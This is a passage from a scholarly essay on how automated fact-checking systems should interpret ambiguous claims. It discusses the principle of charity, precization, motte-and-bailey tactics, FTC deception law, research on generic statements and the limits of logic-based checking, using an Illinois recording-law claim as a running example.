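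None of these tests measured how accurately the disambiguation stage detects ambiguity, which is the most important number for this policy. Metropolitansky and Larson leave that measurement to future work. The stage also looks for only two kinds of ambiguity, and its prompt excludes vagueness and generality, so it can treat a claim that omits a condition as clear.

In *Cross-lingual Biography Enrichment via Claim Extraction and Alignment*, another team (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) later adapted Claimify and four other extractors to produce English claims from biographies in English, French, Chinese and Azerbaijani. The adapted Claimify matched human reference claims best in every language. But the annotators had made those reference claims by correcting drafts from a Claimify-style system, which may have favoured Claimify.

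*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* builds a similar check into a single call to a small model. The model first looks for a verifiable claim. It then rewrites the sentence to stand alone, with instructions to use context both to resolve references and to choose between meanings. If several reasonable meanings remain, it stops and returns "Cannot be decontextualized". Otherwise, it lists the relationships within the sentence, such as causes, conditions and who said what, before splitting it into claims. So the claims from the tenant's message about a secretly taped call might keep the word "secretly" after all, if the model detected the ambiguity.

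Training raised the system's average macro-F1 over six test settings from 69.2 to 71.8. Two models without this training, about nine and fifty times its size, scored slightly lower with the same prompt. These scores are for the whole pipeline, so they don't show whether the model refuses the right sentences. Part of the training reward depends on returning a non-empty list of claims, and a refusal doesn't return one, so training may even discourage refusals.

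One of the published errors suggests that the model can miss an ambiguity that context would resolve. The original sentence described Mauro Icardi as a striker for the Turkish football club Galatasaray, on loan from the French club "Paris Saint-Germain and the Argentina national team". Most readers would conclude that Icardi plays for Galatasaray and for Argentina. The model extracted the claim that he was on loan from the national team, and the verifier accepted it. The researchers attribute the error to the verifier's lack of information that national teams don't lend players, but the extracted claim already relied on a reading that few people would choose.

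### Interpreting requests to an assistant

People also ask general-purpose assistants to check claims, and the assistants' developers publish rules for interpreting requests. The 27 October 2025 version of the Model Spec, which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, lists misunderstanding a task as one way an assistant can pursue the wrong goal (OpenAI, 2025). For example, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask questions where appropriate. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* similarly explains that when it is unclear how to apply the Model Spec's rules, its preamble should help to resolve the ambiguity.

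In fact-checking, a verdict depends on an assumption about meaning only when the plausible readings differ in truth, so an assistant can ignore other ambiguities. But a request to check a claim often involves two people's intentions. If a tenant pastes in a landlord's message about recording phone calls and asks whether it is true, the landlord's intention determines what the message asserts, while the tenant's determines what answer would be useful. The tenant may simply want to know whether they can record the next call.

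### When context does not settle the meaning

The policy works worst on claims that come without context, such as a search query or a cropped screenshot. The checker can then only guess what people usually mean by the sentence. Even a system with access to the full text may not look at enough of it. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of the list item "Investing in renewable energy sources," which could be advice or a report of what a company has done. The line introducing the list would show which, but in a long list it may be more than five sentences back.

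Speakers who are vague on purpose cause a different problem. An advertiser who says that most dentists recommend a toothpaste may hope for the broad reading, while planning to fall back on its own survey if anyone complains. It is hard to say which reading the advertiser meant. If the checker asks, the advertiser will give the survey reading, and so choose how its own claim is tested. If the checker relies on how readers understand the sentence, it will probably judge the broad reading, but it can't then claim to report what the advertiser meant. A politician who hasn't decided what a promise covers may have no particular reading in mind. Claimify's test would miss both cases because it doesn't treat vagueness as ambiguity.

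Near-ties make the rule unstable. Liu and colleagues' nine crowdworkers split five to four over the sentence about the banned novel. If readers in general are evenly divided, another group of nine would be as likely to favour the other reading, which could change the verdict. Claimify's requirement that readers agree is a sensible safeguard, although it has no stated threshold for agreement.

An AI system that checks only the most plausible reading of a claim can also reach a verdict that most readers would reject. Suppose that 40% of readers take a claim in a way that makes it true, while 35% and 25% take it in two other ways that both make it false. The system would use the first reading and call the claim true, although 60% of readers understood it to mean something false.

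### The Illinois claim in three settings

"It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation" gets different verdicts under this policy depending on what comes before it:

- "My landlord secretly taped our phone call." The writer means r1, that secretly recording a private conversation without everyone's consent is illegal. Leaving the exemptions aside, the verdict is "supported".
- "I put my phone on the table and pressed record, and my landlord told me to stop." Here the claim is probably r2, that recording any conversation without everyone's consent is illegal. The verdict is "refuted", because the recording was not secret.
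- "Everyone at the meeting agreed to be recorded, but my manager wouldn't allow it." This suggests r3, that recording is illegal even with everyone's consent, and the verdict is again "refuted".

All three verdicts are right, whereas the literal policy would have refuted the claim each time and misled the first writer. If the sentence has no context, and the plausibilities are the 60%, 30% and 10% assumed earlier, the checker selects r1 and returns "supported". Four in ten readers would see a false claim confirmed, unless the checker also told them which reading it had judged. Claimify would probably not warn them, because the sentence has no unclear references and its grammar is plain. Its brackets wouldn't help either, because there would be no context to put in them.

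## Checking the most defensible reading

During a dispute over nuclear waste in Manitoba, the president of Atomic Energy of Canada said that reactor wastes could be "safely disposed of" in deep underground vaults. If "safely" means without any risk, the claim is very hard to defend. If it means with a small, acceptable risk, the claim is more likely to be true. *A New Approach to Charity* (Govier, 1987) recommends the second reading, as long as the speaker seems to be arguing sincerely.

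Her recommendation applies the principle of charity. A checker can make it a policy by judging whichever plausible reading of a claim is easiest to defend, even if another is more probable. Perplexity's prompt for checking social-media posts contains a mild version of this policy, which allows loose wording as long as the main assertion holds.

### Charity as a condition of understanding

The principle began as a rule for translators. In 1959, Neil Wilson proposed that a name refers to whichever individual makes the largest number of the speaker's statements true. If somebody says that Caesar conquered Gaul, crossed the Rubicon and married Boudica, the name refers to Julius Caesar, who did two of those things, not to Boudica's husband, who did one. W. V. O. Quine extended the idea to whole languages. A translator who finds that a people keeps asserting absurdities should first suspect a mistake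 in the translation.

Donald Davidson made the strongest claim for charity. He concluded that it is not optional, because to understand people at all we must "count them right in most matters". Lewiński, in *The Paradox of Charity* (2012), illustrates this with Davidson's example of Kurt, a German speaker who says "Es regnet". An English speaker who knows no German can notice that Kurt accepts the sentence when it is raining nearby, and conclude that it means "It's raining". But this works only if Kurt is usually right about the weather, because if he might always be wrong, the sentence could just as well mean that it's dry.

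A speaker can be right about most things and still be wrong about recording law, so Davidson's argument gives a fact-checker no reason to favour the true reading of a particular claim. The checker already knows the language, and Govier objects to treating a neighbour's unclear sentence like an unknown language, since we understand nearly everything else the neighbour says. She also cites Paul Thagard and Richard Nisbett's example of Hegel, who wrote that a thing moves because it is both here and not here at the same moment. A translator could remove the contradiction, but Hegel evidently meant it. Another problem is that someone who never attributed a false belief to anybody could not correct one.

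### Charity as a way of assessing arguments

Michael Scriven's textbook *Reasoning* (1976) gave students of argument a more practical principle: make the best interpretation of a text, not the worst. Scriven thought it unfair to exploit a slip of the tongue, and also unwise, because the speaker can escape the objection by slightly rewording a careless sentence. Johnson, in *Charity Begins at Home* (1981), accepts both reasons and adds that charity discourages nit-picking.

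In *Why Be Charitable?* (1982), Adler looked for a reason to read charitably that was more closely tied to finding the truth. He borrowed one from Karl Popper, who valued severe tests of scientific theories. A better version of an argument may survive after a critic refutes a weak one, but if the best version fails, the whole line of reasoning is probably flawed. Govier replies that a critic who improves somebody's premises learns whether the conclusion follows from the improved premises, which is a different question.

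Reading people charitably can also help them learn. Aikin and Casey, in *Don't Feed The Trolls* (2014), describe a student who doubts that people could choose principles of justice while knowing nothing about themselves, as a thought experiment by John Rawls requires. The teacher restates this doubt as the objection that social relations make us who we are. The student probably hadn't thought it through that far, but now knows how to develop it.

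These reasons support different amounts of charity. Govier, in *Uncharitable Thoughts About Charity* (1981), found three principles in Scriven's advice. The first, which nobody disputes, only requires critics to read carefully and notice irony and qualifications. The second requires them to extract the best possible argument, adding and deleting material as needed. Govier rejects it because critics would be assessing arguments they wrote themselves. The third falls between these and requires critics to choose the most plausible interpretation when the text supports several equally. Govier considers this one reasonable with some clarification.

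Johnson illustrates where the stronger principle leads with an example from 1981, when the US Senate questioned William French Smith, the nominee for attorney general, about belonging to two clubs that discriminated against women and minorities. Smith replied that belonging to an all-male club was no more evidence of discrimination than being in the Boy Scouts or on the Davis Cup tennis team. A charitable critic might delete the tennis team as an obviously bad comparison, but that would leave little of Smith's argument. Johnson thinks Smith should get the benefit of the doubt, but if that was his reasoning, he should answer for it rather than have critics cover it up.

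The "strongest" reading of a claim can mean the boldest or the easiest to defend. Lewiński gives the example of someone who won't go out with a man "because mathematicians are so boring". The boldest reading of the premise is that all mathematicians are boring, which is the easiest to refute and so, as Lewiński understands Adler, gives the most severe test. The easiest reading to defend is that some mathematicians are boring. Checkers who follow the charitable policy want the reading that is easiest to defend.

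But a premise that is easy to defend may not support the speaker's conclusion. In another of Lewiński's examples, someone says, "Don't trust him, he's a liar." If "liar" means someone who has lied, a single lie proves the claim, but one lie is a poor reason never to trust someone. The argument is good only if "liar" means a habitual liar, which needs more evidence. A checker that splits a text into separate claims can easily miss this, because it may confirm each claim on the reading that is easiest to defend without checking whether the claims, read that way, still support the writer's conclusion.

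### A rule with a threshold

The policy needs a limit on how unusual a reading can be. Let t be the lowest plausibility at which a reading still counts. From the readings that reach t, the checker picks a true one if it can. Failing that, it picks one that the evidence leaves unsettled, and it picks a false one only if nothing else remains:

verdict = the most favourable vi among the readings with pi ≥ t

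When a system checks the most defensible reading of a claim, "supported" means that at least one plausible reading is true, and "refuted" means that all of them are false. Its refutations are therefore more informative than its confirmations.

Changing the threshold for how many readers must hold a reading before it counts can reverse the verdict, even when the evidence stays the same. Suppose 80% of readers take the advertisement's claim that most dentists recommend a toothpaste to be about dentists in general, which makes it false, and 20% take it to be about those in the manufacturer's survey, which makes it true. With a threshold of 10%, both readings count and the verdict is "supported", but with a threshold of 25%, only the first counts and the verdict is "refuted".

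If the threshold t is close to zero, almost any claim passes, since someone might read it in a way that makes it true. If only the most probable reading meets t, the checker judges that reading, as it would under the policy of checking the intended meaning. If t is above 50%, there may be no reading left to judge. Raising t can turn "supported" into "refuted", but never the reverse, because it only removes readings.

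Govier's moderate principle is stricter than a low threshold because it uses charity only to break ties between equally plausible readings, and the toothpaste example has no such tie. A checker could approximate her principle by counting only readings that are nearly as plausible as the leading one, for example at least 80% as plausible.

That version makes the verdict more stable in near-ties, such as the five-to-four split among Liu and colleagues' crowdworkers over the banned novel. A charitable checker would consider both readings and confirm the sentence if either was true, regardless of which had the majority. The verdict is still unstable when a reading's plausibility is close to the threshold, because a sample of nine people can't show whether it is 9% or 11%.

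The verdict can also depend on how the checker divides the readings. Suppose the checker splits the survey reading of the advertisement in two, because some readers think the dentists chose this toothpaste above all others and some think they named it among several. If each version has a plausibility of 10%, neither reaches the 15% threshold, although the undivided reading did.

To read a claim charitably, the checker must also judge every plausible reading before choosing one, since any of them could turn out to be true. Its mistakes then affect how it interprets the speaker. Govier warns that people who try to make others sound sensible tend to attribute their own views to them. A model that had learned Illinois law from web pages written in 2012 would rate r2, the claim that recording any conversation without everyone's consent is illegal, as defensible. It might then choose r2 as the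 charitable reading and confirm it, although r2 is now false.

### Precization

The Norwegian philosopher Arne Naess developed a way to make the choice of reading explicit. Naess and Gullvåg (1996), in *Vagueness and Ambiguity*, outline the theory behind it. One sentence is a plausible interpretation of another if the two would mean the same to many people in many situations. Write I(T) for the set of plausible interpretations of a sentence T. Then T1 is more precise than T0 if:

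I(T1) ⊊ I(T0)

In other words, T1 rules out at least one interpretation of T0 and adds none. Replacing T0 with T1 is what Naess called precization. The Illinois claim allows two such steps:

| Sentence | Readings left |
|---|---|
| It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation. | r1, r2, r3 |
| It is illegal in Illinois to record a conversation without everyone's consent. | r1, r2 |
| It is illegal in Illinois to record a private conversation secretly and without everyone's consent. | r1 |

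The second sentence still allows r1 because some readers will assume that a recording made without consent is secret.

A checker can stop once the remaining readings are all true or all false. Under the law of 2010, the second sentence would have been precise enough, because r1 and r2 were both true. Today r1 is true and r2 is false, so the checker must continue to the third sentence.

Precization differs from adding information. Naess and Gullvåg point out that "There is a tall bald man at the door" is more specific than "There is a man at the door", but the shorter sentence only omits the man's height and hair and isn't ambiguous about them. Similarly, "It is illegal in Illinois to secretly record a private phone call with a landlord without the landlord's consent" follows from r1, but hardly anyone would use the original claim to mean only that. Naess's definition of "more precise" also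 concerns ambiguity, not vagueness. The third sentence in the table has one reading, but people can still disagree about whether a conversation in a half-empty café is private.

A checker of intended meaning would replace the claim with a more precise sentence that fits the reading most readers favour, while a charitable checker would choose one closer to the truth. The method doesn't determine which sentence to prefer, but both checkers can use the definition to test whether the new sentence is faithful to the old one.

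Naess and Gullvåg describe a conversation in which such a test matters. A says that a welfare society cannot exist without socialism. B disagrees, because several European countries have been welfare societies under non-socialist governments. A replies that A only meant that a social ideology must have a strong influence in the country, and B agrees. Naess and Gullvåg suggest that the disagreement was merely verbal, but add that the later agreement might be too. If people could plausibly have understood A's first sentence as A later explained it, A has made it more precise. Otherwise A has replaced it with a different claim, and B's objection to the first one stands.

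### Putting words in a speaker's mouth

A critic creates a straw man by distorting someone's position to make it easier to refute. Charitable interpretation is supposed to prevent this, but Lewiński argues that being charitable to one side of a dispute often means being uncharitable to the other.

In his example, B tells A that the weekend wasn't bad because "some of us managed to get a ticket" to a sold-out concert. A asks how many. Suppose that only one person got in, and A objects to the word "some". Logicians use it to mean at least one, but in ordinary conversation it suggests three or more. An analyst can't choose a meaning that is charitable to both speakers, because under the logicians' meaning A has attacked a straw man, and under the ordinary meaning B has said something false.

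Lewiński proposes that the analyst first look for an unequivocal reading, and then for one that both sides accept. If the two sides can't be consulted, the analyst looks for a reading that is charitable to both. If doubt remains, who gets the benefit of it depends on the context. The person making the claim gets it in a classroom or a friendly discussion, but the critic gets it in a criminal trial or peer review, because those institutions accept a claim only after it has survived strict criticism. So a judge shouldn't rescue a prosecutor's vague accusation by finding a reading of it that is true.

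Aikin and Casey use the term "iron man" for the opposite of a straw man, a version of somebody's position that is stronger than the original. In 2012, Lesley Stahl of CBS News interviewed Eric Cantor, a Republican leader in the House of Representatives. By their account, Cantor wrongly denied that Ronald Reagan had ever raised taxes. A blogger defended Cantor by saying that tax rates were much lower when Reagan left office than when he arrived. That claim is easier to defend, but Stahl and Cantor weren't discussing it. Improving Cantor's claim turned Stahl's correct objection into a straw man and made her look dishonest for stating a fact.

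They accept some iron men, such as the teacher's development of a student's half-formed objection. They consider iron-manning a fallacy in four situations: when the improved argument is unlikely to be relevant or to succeed, when improving it takes time away from more important questions, when it encourages the speaker to produce more bad arguments, and when it makes earlier critics seem to have attacked a straw man. The last is the most serious for a fact-checker, because many false claims already have critics by the time someone asks about them. Stevens (2025), in *Avoiding toxic charity in argumentation*, similarly warns that charitable interpretations can distort arguments, the problem charity is meant to prevent.

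A defender of the policy can answer much of this by applying the threshold. Very few people who hear that Reagan never raised taxes would take it to mean that he lowered them overall, so a careful checker would exclude that reading. The concert example is harder, because both meanings of "some" are common enough to count. The checker can at least avoid attributing the charitable reading to B by saying that the statement is true if "some" means at least one, which is a fact about the sentence. Govier similarly distinguishes interpreting from reconstructing. A modern philosopher can build a good argument from the surviving fragments of Heraclitus, provided nobody presents it as Heraclitus's own.

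### Retreating to the claim that is easy to defend

The charitable policy is most vulnerable to speakers who want listeners to hear one claim and critics to test another. In *The Vacuity of Postmodernist Methodology*, Shackel (2005) calls one version of this tactic a Troll's Truism, a slightly ambiguous statement that makes an exciting falsehood seem believable because it can also express a trivial truth. On the blog Practical Ethics, Shackel later gave the example "morality is socially constructed", which sounds like the radical view that nothing is right or wrong except by convention. If challenged, the speaker can say that "morality" only meant people's beliefs about right and wrong, which society obviously influences.

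The other name, "motte and bailey doctrine", comes from medieval castles. A motte is a mound with a stone tower on it, safe but unpleasant to live in, and a bailey is the desirable land around it, which is hard to hold against a serious attack. The defenders live in the bailey and retreat to the motte only while they are under attack. In the doctrine, the bailey is a bold claim that its supporters want to assert, and the motte is a modest one that they can defend. They assert the bold claim until someone objects, fall back on the modest one, and later return to the bold one.

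Shackel insists that "motte and bailey" describes a doctrine, meaning a body of claims, rather than a fallacy in a single argument. The doctrine need not contain an ambiguous sentence, since the motte and the bailey may be worded quite differently. One person can also defend the motte while another advances the bailey. A checker that looks at one sentence at a time could therefore miss the tactic while confirming the motte every time someone asks about it.

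When a claim is a Troll's Truism, a charitable checker falls back to the defensible reading on the speaker's behalf. If the checker confirms the toothpaste claim as a statement about the survey, the advertiser can print "fact-checked" next to the original sentence, which most people will still read as a claim about dentists in general.

The obvious defence is to attach the verdict to the more precise sentence. "Supported: most dentists in the manufacturer's survey recommended the toothpaste" is less useful to the advertiser, although the advertiser could still quote only the word "Supported". A higher threshold would also help, as would considering how the speaker uses the claim. Someone who argues that you should buy the toothpaste because dentists in general prefer it is relying on the broad reading, so they can't fairly ask the checker to judge the narrow one.

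Sometimes charity is not warranted at all. Drawing on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation as a cooperative activity, Govier bases charity on the presumption that people who argue are trying to give good reasons for what they believe. Evidence can overturn this presumption, and she sees no case for extending even moderate charity to a twenty-second television advertisement. Lewiński would deny charity to speakers who are vague on purpose.

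A checker needs evidence before accusing anyone of retreating from a bold claim to a more defensible one. Shackel, whose main targets are postmodernists, cites the literary scholar Stanley Fish, who wrote that sociologists of science regard the world as real and only our accounts of it as socially constructed. Shackel treats this as a retreat, whereas Fish presented it as what the sociologists had been saying all along. To settle the matter, a checker would need to look beyond that one sentence and find the same people asserting the bolder claim elsewhere. Without that evidence, a critic could call any sensible clarification a retreat.

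### Whether a checker owes charity to the speaker

The reasons for charity were mostly written for people who argue with each other or study arguments. A fact-checker usually works for a third person, who wants to know whether to believe a claim. This difference weakens some of the reasons more than others.

The practical reason is much weaker for a checker, which isn't trying to win, though its verdicts should still hold up if the claim is slightly reworded. Adler's reason also partly applies, because a user who wants to know whether a claim has any merit will learn more from a test of its best version than from a refutation of a careless phrase. But this is a reason to examine the defensible reading, not to report only that reading.

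Fairness to the speaker also matters, because a verdict of "refuted" can damage the reputation of someone who meant something true. But Stahl also had a claim to fairness, and so do the readers. *Charity for Moral Reasons?* defends a duty of charity that other considerations can outweigh and that requires more effort in some types of dialogue than in others. On that view, a checker could owe a speaker some charity without having to rule in their favor.

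Govier's best example is a 1984 newspaper column in which William Gold wrote that the nuclear weapons then in place "will not disappear". This could mean never, not in our lifetimes, or not in the next ten or twenty years. The last is a fairly safe prediction and the first is a very bold one. Govier argues that readers might accept the sentence because the modest reading is plausible, and then come to believe the bold one without noticing the difference. Because Gold had perhaps 100,000 readers and the subject was so serious, she thinks a critic who also has a substantial audience has a duty to point out the ambiguity, not just choose the most plausible reading on his behalf.

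Her argument applies more strongly to a popular AI system than to a newspaper critic, because the system has a much larger audience. Checking a public claim also seems closer to peer review than to a friendly conversation, so Lewiński's procedure would give the benefit of the doubt to the critics.

The charitable policy can serve users poorly even in what might seem its best case, when a writer is checking their own draft and the speaker and the user are the same person. If most readers will take a sentence in a way that makes it false, "supported" is less useful to the writer than more precise wording, which they could put into the draft before anyone else read it.

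### The charitable verdict on the Illinois claim

Without context or exemptions, the charitable verdict is "supported" at any threshold up to 60%, because we assumed earlier that r1 is 60% plausible. A checker that evaluates the intended meaning gives the same verdict.

The policies lead to different verdicts when the context favours a false reading. The table lists assumed plausibilities for four settings and the charitable verdict at three thresholds.

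| What comes before the claim | r1 / r2 / r3 | t = 2% | t = 10% | t = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 / 30 / 10 | supported | supported | supported |
| "My landlord secretly taped our phone call." | 90 / 7 / 3 | supported | supported | supported |
| "I put my phone on the table and pressed record, and my landlord told me to stop." | 15 / 75 / 10 | supported | refuted or supported, depending on the use made of the claim | refuted |
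| "Everyone at the meeting agreed to be recorded, but my manager wouldn't allow it." | 3 / 7 / 90 | supported | refuted | refuted |

In the third setting, r1 meets a 10% threshold, so the rule by itself returns "supported". But if the landlord is using the claim to argue that this particular recording was illegal, r1 doesn't support that argument, because nobody recorded secretly. The argument depends on r2, which is false. A checker that only reads the sentence charitably will tell the tenant that the landlord was right, while one that considers the whole argument will refute the claim. With a 2% threshold, the policy confirms the claim even for someone whose colleagues had all agreed to the recording.

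The charitable policy follows changes in the law better than the literal policy. With no context and a threshold of 10%, its verdict is "supported" in 2010, when r1 and r2 were both true, "refuted" in mid-2014, when Illinois had no eavesdropping statute, and "supported" again today. The literal policy's verdict is "refuted" on all three dates.

A charitable checker would also confirm the opposite claim, "It is legal in Illinois to record a conversation", since many people would assume it means recording with everyone's consent. A checker following the literal policy would refute both claims.

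## Checking what the audience will believe

A checker can also leave the speaker aside and start from the people who will read the claim. Under this policy, a claim fails if a substantial share of its audience would take it in a way that is false, whatever else the words allow. Let s be the smallest share that counts as substantial:

misled share = the sum of pi over the readings with vi = 0

verdict = "refuted" if the misled share is at least s

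If 80% of readers take the toothpaste advertisement to be about dentists in general, the misled share is 80%, and the claim fails at any threshold up to that. This checker refutes a claim if even one common reading is false, so its "supported" verdict means that few readers will come away believing something false. The same verdict is less informative from a charitable checker, which confirms any claim that has one plausible true reading.

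The case for the policy is that fact-checking exists to protect audiences, and a false belief does the same harm whether it came from a false sentence or a true one. A checker that considers the audience would therefore fail the post that wrongly suggested Dana had committed a crime, even though FActScore gave it a perfect score.

### How true statements convey false beliefs

Paul Grice explained much of this in *Logic and Conversation* (1975). He held that listeners assume speakers are cooperating, which means saying what they have grounds to believe, giving as much information as the conversation needs, staying relevant and being clear. When a speaker's words alone don't seem to meet these standards, listeners infer an unstated meaning that would. In one of Grice's examples, a professor recommends a student for a philosophy job by praising only his English and his attendance. The reader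 infers that the student is no good at philosophy, since otherwise the professor would have praised his philosophical ability. If the student is brilliant at philosophy, the letter has misled its reader without containing a false sentence.

Grice also gave a test for separating what a sentence states from what it suggests. A speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradiction. "Some of the patients recovered" suggests that not all of them did, but a speaker can add "and in fact all of them did." Adding "and in fact none of them did" would be a contradiction, because the sentence states that some recovered.

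Omissions mislead in a similar way. A landlord might advertise a flat as five minutes from the station without mentioning that the station has closed. Selective comparison is also an omission, because the speaker leaves out comparisons that point the other way. Suppose a town had 100 burglaries in one year, 200 in the next and 160 in the third. The mayor can truthfully announce that burglaries fell by 20% in a year, although they are 60% higher than two years earlier.

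These suggestions complicate the formula for the misled share. The plausibilities of a sentence's readings can be added because each reader takes the sentence in only one way, but a reader can draw several conclusions from it at once. The checker therefore has to count each misled reader once, however many false conclusions that reader draws. If 15% of readers draw one false conclusion and 15% draw another, the misled share could be anything from 15% to 30%, depending on how many draw both.

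Many people think that misleading someone with a true sentence is less bad than lying. Adler defended that view in *Lying, Deceiving, or Falsely Implicating* (1997), partly because listeners share responsibility for the conclusions they draw. Jennifer Saul, in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), argues that the difference usually doesn't matter morally. In one example, George wants to kill Frieda, who is severely allergic to peanuts, so he cooks her a meal with peanut oil. She asks whether he put any peanuts in, and he truthfully says no. It would be odd to think better of George because he avoided lying. Saul makes an exception for settings such as the courtroom, which fits the Supreme Court's view that Bronston's questioner should have noticed the evasive answer and asked again.

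A checker can adopt the policy without settling this debate, because Frieda needs the same warning either way. The debate matters more when the checker comments on the speaker's honesty.

### The standard in American advertising law

The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces a law against deceptive advertising, set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress (FTC, 1983). An advertisement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances about something material, meaning something likely to affect what they buy or do. The Commission does not have to show that the advertisement deceived anyone.

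When an advertisement conveys several meanings to reasonable consumers and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one, even if the main message is accurate. Misleading a "significant minority" of those consumers is enough. The FTC doesn't say how large that minority must be, but in a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court said it would be hard to overturn a finding of deception if the advertisement had misled 15%, or even 10%, of the buying public.

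Under the "reasonable" standard, a claim isn't deceptive just because a few people misunderstand it. The FTC quotes one of its 1963 decisions, which said that a few people may believe all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but that this doesn't make it deceptive for an American bakery to use the name. If a seller aims an advertisement at a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it. Terminally ill people, for example, may be more susceptible to promises of a cure, while doctors can use their own knowledge to judge an advertisement for a prescription drug.

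A case against J. B. Williams, which sold the tonic Geritol as a remedy for tiredness, shows how the test applies to a claim's scope. Geritol helped only the small minority of tired people who lacked iron. The claim that it relieves tiredness was therefore true on a narrow reading but false on the broad one that a tired person would naturally assume. A charitable checker could have confirmed the claim by picking the narrow reading. In 1965 the Commission found that the missing fact, that Geritol would not help most tired people, was material because people who buy a remedy expect it to work for them. A federal appeals court upheld the decision in 1967.

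The Commission also judges the advertisement as a whole, which an appeals court described as viewing "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". On Listerine's label, the words "Kills Germs By Millions On Contact" came just before a list of uses that included colds and sore throats. The Commission concluded in 1975 that together they conveyed that Listerine could prevent or cure colds because it killed germs. Software that split the label into atomic claims could miss that message, because neither part states it on its own.

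Qualifications help only if people notice them. Litton Industries advertised survey results and disclosed in fine print that the surveys covered only agencies Litton had authorised. The Commission held that the fine print did not correct the headline's description of who had taken part. The toothpaste advertisement had almost exactly the same problem. In the Litton case, the Commission accepted another fine-print qualification, "Litton and one other brand", because it mattered less.

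Fact-checkers can borrow most of this standard, but one part would be too harsh for fact-checking. The FTC treats an objective advertising claim without a reasonable basis as deceptive, even if nobody has shown it to be false, because such a claim implies that the seller has grounds for it. A company can test its product before advertising it, but someone who repeats an unsettled rumour to a friend usually can't check it first, so "not enough evidence" is a fairer verdict on the rumour.

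### What people infer from general statements

To apply the policy, a checker needs to know what people conclude from a sentence. Some of the best evidence concerns generics, which are general statements without a word like "all" or "most", such as "Ravens are black." Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic Statements Require Little Evidence for Acceptance but Have Powerful Implications*, invented animals so that participants couldn't rely on what they already knew. For example, they told one group "Lorches have purple feathers" and asked what percentage of lorches had them. They told another group that 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of lorches had purple feathers and asked whether the sentence was true.

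People in the first group inferred that about 95% of the animals had the feature. For the second group, the researchers averaged the percentages at which each participant answered "true". *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* (Cella, Marchak and colleagues, 2022) reports an average of about 70%, and *Children's Developing Intuitions About the Truth Conditions and Implications of Novel Generics* (Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen, 2015) reports about 65%. Some people accepted a generic when only 10% of the animals fitted it. For sentences with "most", both groups averaged about 80%.

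These averages can overstate the minimum evidence that people require. Someone who understands "most" as "more than half" would accept the sentence at 70% and 90%, which average 80%. So even though the two figures for "most" match, there is a gap between the 51% that would make the sentence true and the 80% or so that people infer from it. The gap for generics is wider, but the experiment can't show that generics are unique, because "most" was the only quantifier it included.

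The basic result has held up well. Cella and colleagues repeated the experiment with 112 American adults, added a 100% level, and found a difference of almost two standard deviations between the two tasks. In a second study, 213 adults answered questions about either animals or groups of people on an imaginary island. The gap was about the same size for both, even though other participants had judged the groups of people to be more varied than the animals. Brandone and colleagues found that even four- and five-year-olds infer that a generic applies to nearly every member of a kind, though they accept generics at a wide range of percentages.

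So a checker that accepts "Boys are good at sports" because some boys are approves a sentence from which many readers infer something much broader. Adding the actual percentage would prevent that. But people know more about boys than about lorches, and background knowledge can limit what they infer. Most people accept the sentence "Mosquitoes carry the West Nile virus", although fewer than 1% of mosquitoes carry it. Cella and colleagues cite earlier work in which people gave lower estimates for generics about dangerous traits of familiar kinds, such as "Ticks carry Lyme disease", than for other generics. A checker shouldn't assume that every generic leads readers to estimate 95%.

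### Why a logically sound claim can still mislead

Systems that check claims with formal logic can translate a sentence correctly, prove it correctly, and still approve something misleading. Chan, Gaizauskas and Zhao (2026), in *Logical Soundness Is Not a Reliable Criterion for Neurosymbolic Fact-Checking with LLMs*, argue this about systems in which a language model writes the formulas and a solver tests them. These systems accept a claim if it is logically sound, meaning it follows validly from true premises. But people also draw conclusions from the claim that don't follow from those premises.

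Suppose a system has verified that tariffs for France will go up by 10%, and must check the claim that tariffs "for either France or some other European countries" will go up by 10%. The claim passes a logical check, because A entails "A or B" for any B. But people who hear "A or B" normally conclude that B is possible, and the system has no evidence that any other country's tariffs might rise.

Chan and colleagues list several more claims that follow from the same premise:

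| Logically sound claim | What people tend to infer |
|---|---|
| If interest rates do not decrease, tariffs for France will go up 10%. | If interest rates do decrease, the tariffs will not go up 10%. |
| It is possible that tariffs for France will go up 10%. | It is possible that they will not. |
| The premise stated twice, joined by "and" | The tariffs will go up twice. |

The first claim is sound because standard logic treats "if B then A" as false only when B is true and A is false, which can't happen if A is certain. Another of their examples is closer to everyday misinformation: "John had a fight with Marilyn and decided to break up with her." In logic, "and" doesn't specify an order, but readers assume that the fight came first and probably led to the decision. If John decided before the fight, both halves of the sentence are still true, but the sentence is misleading.

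Their proposed remedy is called claim expansion. A language model lists the conclusions that readers are likely to draw, and the logical system checks each one:

score = conclusions that the premises support / all conclusions listed

If the model lists "tariffs for France will rise" and "tariffs for other countries may rise", the "either… or" claim scores 1/2. If it also lists "tariffs for France will change" and "tariffs for France will not fall", the score rises to 3/4, although the claim is just as misleading. Trivial truths raise FActScore's scores too. The basic formula also gives equal weight to a conclusion that 5% of readers would draw and one that 90% would draw. Chan and colleagues suggest discounting conclusions the model is less confident about, which might help if its confidence tracked how many people draw them.

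They consider three objections. The first is that a checker could keep the requirement of soundness and add a second test. They reply that this would reject conclusions people are right to accept. For example, someone told that the Federal Reserve may raise interest rates by 0.5% naturally infers that it also may not raise them by that much, though this doesn't follow logically. The second is that propagandists prefer simple assertions to "either… or" sentences. They answer that automated systems could learn to produce whatever gets past a logical filter. The third is that users could inspect the proof. They reply that many users won't, or won't know how to use it to spot a misleading conclusion.

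The argument shows that soundness isn't sufficient. It doesn't show how often claims of this kind mislead people in practice, and nobody would normally repeat the sentence about French tariffs twice. Chan and colleagues also report no test of claim expansion. They advise against training models to follow formal logic strictly because the models might become worse at predicting ordinary inferences, but that risk is speculative too, since logicians can still understand ordinary conversation.

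### Whether models are misled themselves

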